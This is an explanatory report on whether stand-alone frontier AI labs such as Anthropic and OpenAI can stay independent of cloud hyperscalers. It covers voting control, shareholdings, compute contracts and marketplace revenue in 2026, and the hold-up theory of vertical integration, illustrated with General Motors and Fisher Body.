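# Forecasting whether frontier AI labs will stay independent of the cloud hyperscalers

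## What it means for an AI lab to be independent

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known ones that do not belong to a bigger company. Both train their models mostly on computers rented from other companies, some of which also own shares in them, resell their models and sell rival models. People who discuss how long the labs can stay independent on those terms tend to talk past each other, because "independent" can mean at least four things.

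### From rented chips to revenue

A model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model gives good answers. Ordinary processors cannot do this at the scale of a modern model. Developers need large numbers of specialised AI chips, wired together to share one calculation, as Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, explained in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The industry calls this capacity compute. Frontier training means the largest training runs in the world at a given time.

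Those runs use only part of a lab's compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a lab pays for many chips that earn nothing directly, and relies on the revenue from inference.

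That money comes from chatbot subscriptions and from companies that pay by usage when their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Many businesses buy access to the same model through their existing account with a cloud company, which keeps a fee.

A lab signs for compute years ahead, sometimes under a take-or-pay commitment, which requires it to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If the lab overestimates demand, it pays for idle chips, and if it underestimates demand, it has to turn customers away. A lab with a rich partner can survive either mistake more easily.

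The partners are mostly hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres on a global scale and rent out storage and computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. Epoch AI also counts Meta, which has enormous data centres but no cloud division, and sometimes Oracle. It estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

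Neoclouds are smaller alternatives to the hyperscalers. Capacity's *What is a neocloud, and why does it matter for digital infrastructure?* (2026) defines one as a cloud provider built specifically around AI chips, whereas a hyperscaler's business is based on general-purpose computing. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 850 megawatts of working data centre capacity, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI was using about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, more than CoreWeave could have supplied.

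### The mill and the bakery

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of production. The supplier of an input is upstream and its buyer is downstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies these standard terms to the chain from minerals to AI models.

Suppose a valley has one flour mill and one bakery. The flour for a cake costs the mill $2 to make, and the bakery has no other costs. The village would take 100 cakes a day if they were free, and buys ten fewer for each dollar added to the price. If the mill and the bakery are separate firms, each adds its own margin. The mill maximises its profit by charging $6 for the flour, the bakery then charges $8 for the cake, and the village buys 20. The mill earns $80 a day and the bakery $40. If the bakery buys the mill, the most profitable price falls to $6, the village buys 40 cakes, and the joint firm earns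 $160, which is $40 more than the two earned separately. Customers are better off too. The merger removes a problem economists call double marginalisation, and Akimitsu credits the result to Spengler in 1950.

If a second bakery opens after the purchase, the merged firm can refuse to sell it flour, or can deliver late and charge more. This is called foreclosure. A mill can also exploit a bakery without a merger, by waiting until the bakery has built its ovens around one kind of flour and then raising the price. This is called hold-up, and the fear of it is a reason for a buyer to own its supplier.

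A cloud company supplies a lab with computing power as a mill supplies a bakery with flour. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how the chain can extend further, since a company may also own the office software or search engine that puts the model in front of users. Unlike a bakery with only one mill nearby, a lab can choose among several cloud companies. Where those companies compete, their margins are thinner, so a merger with a lab saves less.

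### Four tests

Asking whether a lab is independent may mean asking who holds its votes, who holds the economic interest in it, who supplies its compute, or which companies its revenue comes through.

Votes decide who sits on the board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive and approves a sale of the company. Economic interest is the claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. In a company with one class of share, each share carries both. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Anthropic separates votes from economic interest to an unusual degree. Under the terms in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of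 the general vote and no claim on profits. Another class, also with no claim on profits, lets a trust elect most of the board. A third, which goes mainly to business partners, has the full economic rights of an ordinary share and no vote except where the law requires one.

A minority stake is a holding too small to control a company, whether or not it carries votes. It can still matter a lot. A cloud company with a large stake in a lab gains when the lab's models beat its own, which must complicate how it views the competition. Non-voting shares can also gain votes. Anthropic's partner shares, for example, generally become ordinary voting shares when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

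The compute test measures how much of a lab's work depends on one supplier and how hard it would be to leave. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, distinguishes contractual dependence from technical dependence. A lab's contracts may let it switch suppliers even though its software, tuned over years to one kind of chip, would need much work to run well on another. BCLP argues that a company can renegotiate a contract but can't remove a technical dependence through negotiation.

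The revenue test is whether another company stands between the lab and its customers. A cloud company that resells a model keeps a fee and can see the lab's pricing. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, according to prospectus figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Revenue can also understate a lab's dependence. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from its models hosted by Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the customers who use those models don't appear in OpenAI's sales.

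Staff at the FTC, the American competition agency, drew similar distinctions when they studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. They separately listed equity and revenue-sharing, control and exclusivity rights, and commitments to spend on cloud services.

### Two imagined labs

A cloud company owns 60% of a hypothetical lab called Alder, but its shares carry no votes. Alder's software runs on several kinds of chip, and the lab rents from three suppliers and can shift its work among them within weeks. No cloud company owns shares in a second hypothetical lab, Birch, which belongs to its founders and some pension funds. But every chip Birch uses sits in one cloud company's data centres, and its software runs on nothing else.

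| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Independent | Independent |
| Economic interest | Dependent: one cloud company has 60% | Independent |
| Compute | Mostly independent | Wholly dependent |
| Revenue | Not settled by the description | Not settled by the description |

If Birch's cloud supplier doubles its prices when their contract ends, Birch has to pay or stop work, while Alder could move to another supplier. If each lab makes a profit of $10 billion, $6 billion of Alder's belongs to its cloud shareholder and none of Birch's does. But a cloud company can receive much of Birch's revenue without owning any of the lab. If Birch takes in $20 billion and spends $12 billion of it on compute, 60% of its revenue goes to its cloud supplier before any profit is calculated.

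The revenue row is blank because Birch's ownership and supply don't determine where its revenue comes from. Birch might sell entirely to its own subscribers, or it might sell through its supplier's marketplace. In the second case it would depend on one company for both supply and sales, so the fact that this company owns no shares in Birch would be little reassurance.

Two forecasters can agree on every fact about two labs, Alder and Birch, and still disagree about which one is independent. A forecaster who goes by shareholdings would say that Birch is independent and Alder is not, while one who goes by compute would say the opposite. A forecast that a lab has, for example, a 70% chance of staying independent for ten years therefore has no definite meaning until the forecaster names the test.

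### Why votes come first

Voting control is the best main test of independence. A lab passes if no larger company can cast most of the lab's votes or choose most of its directors. Alder and Birch both pass. The other three tests measure degrees of dependence by the percentage of equity that cloud companies hold, the share of compute that comes from the largest supplier and the time needed to move it elsewhere, and the share of sales made through cloud marketplaces.

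Defining independence by voting control lets two people agree afterwards on whether a forecast came true, because listed companies have to disclose who holds their votes and control changes hands on a particular date. Votes also settle disagreements between the lab and its partner. A supplier with great leverage but no voting control still has to bargain with a board it did not choose.

There is a serious case against judging independence by votes alone, because that test misses influence like Microsoft's over OpenAI, which provides the best evidence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive supplier of compute, but it had no right to appoint a director, and the board told it less than an hour before the announcement. Microsoft promptly hired Altman and offered jobs to his staff, most of whom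 threatened to leave, and within days the board had taken him back. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

British law recognises three levels of control: a controlling interest, the ability to control a company's policy in practice, and the ability to influence that policy materially. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. After weighing investment and governance, compute supply, and commercial rights, the CMA placed Microsoft at the high end of material influence but short of control, though it acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between the two. Under an older EU merger notice, since replaced, long-term supply agreements combined with structural links could, in exceptional cases, amount to control.

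But the same decision shows why influence of this kind makes a poor main test. The CMA needed fifteen months and a large body of internal documents to judge how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI. During that time OpenAI found new investors and won the right to buy compute elsewhere, and the CMA gave weight to both changes. Influence that depends on supplying a lab weakens when the lab finds other suppliers, whereas a shareholder with a majority of the votes keeps control until it chooses to sell.

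### Stand-alone and integrated labs

Some frontier labs already fail the voting test completely. Google DeepMind is part of Google, Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, belongs to SpaceX. These are integrated labs, meaning frontier labs inside a company with other large businesses, and they mostly use their parents' chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone labs, which no larger company controls. SpaceX is not a hyperscaler, so its purchase of xAI shows that a lab can also lose its independence to a buyer outside the cloud business.

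Vertical integration is therefore already established in frontier AI. It is still unclear whether the stand-alone labs will survive beside the integrated ones, and how much of the frontier training they will do. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give a rough idea of the present balance, in millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip.

| Lab | Compute in use | Type |
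|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Stand-alone |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Integrated |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Stand-alone |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Integrated |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Integrated |

OpenAI and Anthropic together have 48% of the total. The stand-alone share would be 58% if SpaceXAI still counted as a stand-alone company, so its acquisition lowered that share by ten points even though no chips moved. These figures are rough. Google DeepMind's number could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, and the totals cover only five labs and include inference as well as training.

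The stand-alone share can also fall without an acquisition. Google and Meta pay for their labs out of very large existing businesses. If they build computing capacity faster than OpenAI and Anthropic can rent it, those two labs could keep all their current voting control and still do a shrinking share of the world's frontier training.

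## How Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are tied to the cloud companies in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both pass the voting test but do less well on the other three, for different reasons. Anthropic's position is easier to describe because it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish the main terms of its supply and financing deals. OpenAI had made no public filing by mid-November, so outsiders know its position mostly from announcements, suppliers' filings and leaked accounts.

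| Lab | Votes | Economic interest | Compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and a trust | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | About 44% through cloud marketplaces |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft about 27% in October 2025, before later investors diluted it | Mainly Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | Mostly direct sales; Microsoft takes a capped share until 2030 |
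| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | Google's own | Google's products and cloud |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Meta | Mostly Meta's own | Meta's products |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX's own | SpaceX's businesses |

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of that general vote, so they can fill all three seats even if every public shareholder objects. But they cannot elect a majority of the board by themselves, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

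Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". It is meant to keep the company to its legal form as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

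The founders' control could end within a ten-year forecast period. Lichtenberg reported that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

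A cloud company that wanted to buy Anthropic would normally need approval from the board, most of whose members are elected by the trust, and then from shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of the votes. Owning more non-voting stock would not secure either approval.

### What Amazon and Google own

According to the final prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%, all of it non-voting. Lichtenberg valued Amazon's stake at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share.

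Amazon also has convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake in the company to 23.6%. However, Amazon can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic probably exceeds the 12% cap only because the two percentages use different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding, but 12% of about 16.2 billion, which would have to include shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The larger count also fits another figure in the filing, where Anthropic describes the 846.8 million shares it put into its Public Benefit Fund as about 5% of the company.

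The caps, including Google's at 14.99%, are also weaker than they sound because each company can waive its own, as Zinner (2026) noted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The unconverted notes had a face value of $6.2 billion in October, before some converted at the listing. The rest would become shares worth about $128 billion at the offer price, so Amazon has a strong incentive to convert eventually. If it doesn't, it can collect the debt by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

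According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. Amazon would therefore lose a lot by denying Anthropic chips. But it would also like Anthropic to succeed on Amazon's chips rather than a competitor's, so it will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones for compute capacity.

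Google's further financing, originally $20 billion, depends on revenue targets and on conditions in other compute agreements. Google used half of it to buy shares at the listing, as part of a $26 billion private sale to seven companies. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The chipmaker AMD bought $2.5 billion of stock under an earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. Zinner pointed out that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships, still thinks the stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

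### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds are take-or-pay commitments. Its contract with SpaceX works quite differently.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Ways out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
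| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | The same, or non-delivery of a particular block of capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe roughly $20 billion to meet its minimum commitment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that the three cloud minimums together come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms.

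Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, cost even more while they last. Anthropic is renting Nvidia chips in SpaceX's data centres, and the rent reaches about $3.1 billion a month, a rate of $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the chips. Anthropic expected that to happen in December 2026. Either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so both could be over by the end of May.

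The exit clause protects SpaceX at least as much as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May 2026 that SpaceX had asked for the contract's short term. SpaceX then told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). If SpaceX did take the chips back, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace them, which gives SpaceX some hold-up leverage. Anthropic has some leverage too, because a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

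Anthropic may well be the one to leave. It spent $5.0 billion in that quarter on short-term compute, which it said costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) later argued in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX capacity first. Timing is the difficulty, because Anthropic has signed for $213.8 billion of compute and infrastructure under conditional or terminable contracts and expects to pay for nearly all of it after September 2027.

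Broadcom, a chip company, has a third kind of arrangement with Anthropic. It leases computing equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. Interest runs at 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. A deferred rent payment of $1 billion would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. The notes let Anthropic use the chips before they bring in enough revenue to cover the rent, but they also increase its debt to the company that supplies them.

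The equipment lease is part of Anthropic Direct, a programme through which Anthropic leases chips in dedicated data centres that its partners build and manage. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The programme is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that also compete with it. It does less to reduce dependence on Google, because Broadcom supplies Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. In a breakdown of an October draft of the prospectus, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists more than $160 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, which was more than Anthropic had promised to Google's cloud division. Counting Anthropic's suppliers by name therefore understates how much of its compute comes from chips Google designed.

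### Why the published totals differ

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Much of the gap comes from which kinds of commitment each total includes.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as future leases of compute and infrastructure. Forlini called the same sum a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but it involves several providers and terms of one to 20 years, so it seems much more like a collection of leases. She added $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic will receive between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Anthropic leaves that capacity out of its table of obligations because the final cost is uncertain.

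Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. The October filing also included about $269 billion of minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If none of the leases overlap with those minimums, adding the minimums to Forlini's range gives $811 billion to $836 billion, so Mowshowitz probably included all three kinds of promise.

Anthropic then revised the total again in amendments to the filing, to $895.4 billion for commitments of every kind on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about half the total by the end of 2030.

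A large total can also include capacity that never arrives. Cape Fear Advisors identified $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as conditional or terminable. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building. Excluding all conditional or terminable amounts leaves $681.6 billion.

The best measure of Anthropic's dependence on the hyperscalers is the $276.2 billion in minimum payments it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That is about 31% of its $895.4 billion in total commitments. The rest goes to other companies or falls outside those minimums. Anthropic can't easily get out of the minimum payments, but no single cloud company is due more than half of them.

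### Anthropic's sales through the clouds

Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share slipped to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, from 48% in the same months of 2025. Because total revenue rose so fast, this still came to about $14.6 billion.

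Anthropic sells its models through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its fees to the marketplaces rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The marketplaces also bill customers and collect their payments, which would make it awkward for Anthropic to withdraw its models during a dispute. This is partly offset by competition among the three companies for the same business customers.

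The cloud companies gain from Anthropic's success through the fees they collect, the computing Anthropic buys to serve customers, and their shares in Anthropic.

### How OpenAI loosened its tie to Microsoft

OpenAI began with a much closer tie to one company, Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud supplier. Microsoft invested far more in the years around the launch of ChatGPT. In return, it gained a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

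Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, exchanging its investors' old claims for conventional shares in its commercial arm, which became a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, and the non-profit that had controlled OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, in effect trading it for OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

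Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, subject to a cap on the total. Once the payments reach the cap, Microsoft will benefit from OpenAI's growth only through its shareholding, its sales of computing power to OpenAI and its own sales of OpenAI's models.

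In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, with the other $35 billion depending on conditions. It is therefore a large investor in both of the leading stand-alone labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also supplies both and develops competing models.

OpenAI's compute contracts have also spread across several companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), from AIStockWire, a site that keeps a running count of such deals, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. That includes about $300 billion with Oracle (41%), $250 billion with Microsoft (34%) and about $138 billion with Amazon (19%). The Amazon figure is the site's $248 billion for both labs minus Anthropic's $110 billion.

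These sums are less certain than Anthropic's because they include maximum amounts as well as firm orders, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI must spend $300 billion with Oracle or only has the option to. AIStockWire marked $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, but did not mark any other buyer's contracts that way.

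OpenAI's contracts also describe its future spending more than its current spending. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion. About half of those costs, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is more than OpenAI's total revenue. Microsoft bought only $303 million from OpenAI, about 2% of that revenue, so OpenAI depended on Microsoft heavily for compute but hardly at all for direct purchases.

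The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and can replace them. This power comes from special voting rights, not from its 26% of the shares. Microsoft has a larger economic stake, but neither that stake nor its contracts with OpenAI let it choose the board. OpenAI's defence against a takeover is simpler than Anthropic's because one body holds the deciding power, but the Foundation could also remove that defence by changing its mind.

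A stock market listing would make more of OpenAI's terms public. In June 2026 Parekh described rumours that the company had filed confidentially or was about to, but five months later there was still no public prospectus. Without one, its revenue is hard to track. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI did in all of 2025. But Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz thought it had struggled relative to OpenAI because its models had lost ground.

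### The other labs

Google DeepMind trains on Google's TPUs and sells its Gemini models through Google's products and cloud. Google also rents those chips to Anthropic, so the two labs compete for capacity as well as for customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs".

Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shareholder votes. The lab relies on Meta's data centres, but Meta also rents computing power from other companies. AIStockWire counted $65.2 billion of such rental contracts.

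SpaceXAI has the opposite arrangement. SpaceX has enough capacity to lease hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic while training its own Grok models. If SpaceX gives notice on those leases in 2027, it could be because it needs the chips for Grok.

Microsoft develops its own MAI models, and Amazon develops its own Nova models. Both also sell models from the stand-alone labs, so neither has to rely on its own to keep cloud customers. Microsoft doesn't have enough data centres for everything it does, and it ranked third among buyers on AIStockWire's list, with $70.9 billion of contracts.

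Mistral is a smaller stand-alone lab in France. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became its largest shareholder in 2025. Microsoft bought a small stake in 2024 and sells Mistral's models on Azure.

Some Chinese labs are part of cloud companies and others are separate. Like Google, Alibaba develops its own models, Qwen, and also runs a cloud, one of the largest in China. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is in a position closer to Anthropic's, since Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company.

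## The case that the cloud companies will absorb the labs

In January 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, bet that OpenAI would run out of money by July 2027. He wrote in *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money* that Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company would probably absorb it.

Other commentators hold parts of the same view. The economist Noah Smith raised OpenAI's lack of vertical integration as a worry in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (2026), along with its high running costs and the risk that customers will treat rival models as interchangeable. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argued that the big technology companies stop short of controlling the labs only because control would raise red flags. Together with some older economics, these arguments make a case with four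 premises:

1. The cost of frontier training grows faster than the money a stand-alone lab can raise.
2. A lab that adapts its work to one supplier exposes itself to hold-up, and firms merge to escape hold-up.
3. A company with other profitable businesses can sell AI models for less than they cost.
4. When a lab runs short of money, the supplier that also holds its shares and its debt is the natural buyer.

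The hold-up premise gives a lab and its supplier a reason to merge even when both are doing well. Under the other three premises, the lab has to sell itself to whoever can pay because its costs rise while subsidised rivals keep prices down.

### Raising the money

Mallaby is confident that AI will become profitable, because he expects people to find it painful to leave a model that remembers years of their conversations. He worries about how developers will fund themselves until then. Models get better as developers spend more computing power on them, but each improvement costs far more than the one before. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for this from the profits of their older businesses, while OpenAI has to keep persuading investors.

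OpenAI's finances have since moved in the direction he predicted. In January he cited a company projection that it would burn more than $40 billion of cash in 2028. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. That is 80% above its forecast at the start of the year, which must have been about $25 billion. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 and that its annualised revenue has been stuck near $50 billion for two months. OpenAI has also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is struggling to raise even that, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The full $20 billion would cover six months of the burn expected in 2027.

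The best objection is Anthropic, which raised $81 billion from its listing in the same month. Its latest quarterly operating loss was $567 million, compared with $13.5 billion at OpenAI. Investors will clearly finance a stand-alone lab if its sales are growing fast enough, so OpenAI's trouble may be specific to OpenAI. Even OpenAI was promised $110 billion by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank within two months of Mallaby's writing.

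But $80 billion of that came from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell cloud capacity and chips. A lab staying solvent on its suppliers' money is weak evidence against the absorption view. A better test is whether OpenAI can raise large sums from investors who sell it nothing. Its planned listing in the first half of 2027, just before Mallaby's deadline, would test this directly.

### How hold-up works

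The classic account is Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can find excuses to push the rent down towards the $3,500 that the next-best customer would pay, so $2,000 a day is at risk. They called this sum an appropriable quasi-rent. It exists even if hundreds of printers and publishers competed before the deal, because the risk comes from the investment, not from a monopoly.

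In AI the customer can be the exposed party. Take Birch, the hypothetical lab whose software runs on only one cloud company's chips.

1. Before Birch signs anything, two clouds each offer it the capacity it needs for $10 billion a year.
2. Birch signs with one of them for three years and spends those years tuning its software to that cloud's chips. Moving to other chips would now cost $6 billion in engineering and lost time.
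3. The contract ends. The other cloud still quotes $10 billion a year, or $30 billion for the next three years, but with the cost of moving Birch would pay $36 billion.
4. Birch's present supplier can therefore charge almost $12 billion a year. Its own costs haven't changed, and it collects nearly $6 billion extra because Birch can't leave cheaply.

That $6 billion only moves from one company to the other, so it isn't by itself a reason to merge. But if Birch protects itself by spending $1 billion on a spare version of its software for other chips, which it would never otherwise need, the two companies are jointly $1 billion poorer. A merger would save that $1 billion, and it makes sense if running the larger firm adds less than that in costs. The gain from merging can therefore be much smaller than the $6 billion in dispute.

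Birch could instead ask for a ten-year contract at a fixed price. Klein and colleagues accepted that long contracts are the main alternative to a merger, but thought them costly to write and enforce when a lot is at risk. A lab and a cloud company can write a price per chip into a contract more easily than rules for who gets the newest chips first, or how many engineers the supplier sends when a cluster fails. Even a clear contract may not help a lab that would lose months of training while a court decided the case. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) summarises a legal reason for merging given by Oliver Williamson, another founder of the theory. Courts generally stay out of disputes inside a company, so after a merger managers can settle disputes that might otherwise go to court.

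### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is General Motors' (GM) purchase of its supplier Fisher Body, which made closed car bodies. In 1919 GM signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher. The contract protected Fisher, which had to invest in machinery that only suited GM's cars, much as a take-or-pay commitment protects a cloud company that builds data centres for a lab. It also prevented GM from switching to another supplier. GM paid Fisher's costs, excluding the cost of capital, plus 17.6%.

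Demand for closed cars then soared. In Klein's later account, the pricing formula rewarded Fisher for waste, because Fisher earned 17.6 cents on each extra dollar it spent on wages or transport. Fisher therefore used too much labour and put its plants far from GM's, until GM ended the problem by buying the company in 1926.

Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article began the modern study of why firms exist, thought that almost none of this happened. He also said he had helped make the story famous. According to *The holdup game* (2020), economists took little interest in the story until he questioned the importance of hold-up at a 1987 conference.

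Coase (2000) pointed out in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* that GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought the remaining 40% only in 1926. Fisher had built plants close to GM's in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint and elsewhere, and GM had paid for some of them. Fisher brothers sat on GM's board and executive committee, which makes it hard to believe that the brothers were cheating the company. GM also had a long and friendly relationship with A. O. Smith, which made car frames on equipment specialised for GM, without ever needing a merger. Businessmen had told Coase in 1932 that customers often buy the specialised equipment themselves, even when it is in the supplier's factory. Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases chips in data centres that its partners run, is a similar solution.

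In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Ben Klein (2000) gave up part of the original story. He agreed that the contract had worked well until 1924 and that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher built or bought in those years were near GM's. He now argued that the hold-up came in 1925, when GM's demand jumped and Fisher refused to build a plant in Flint. By 2007 he was dating a hold-up to 1922, according to Peter Klein's (2007) summary in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*. The date of the theory's leading example is unsettled, so the example is weak support for a forecast about AI.

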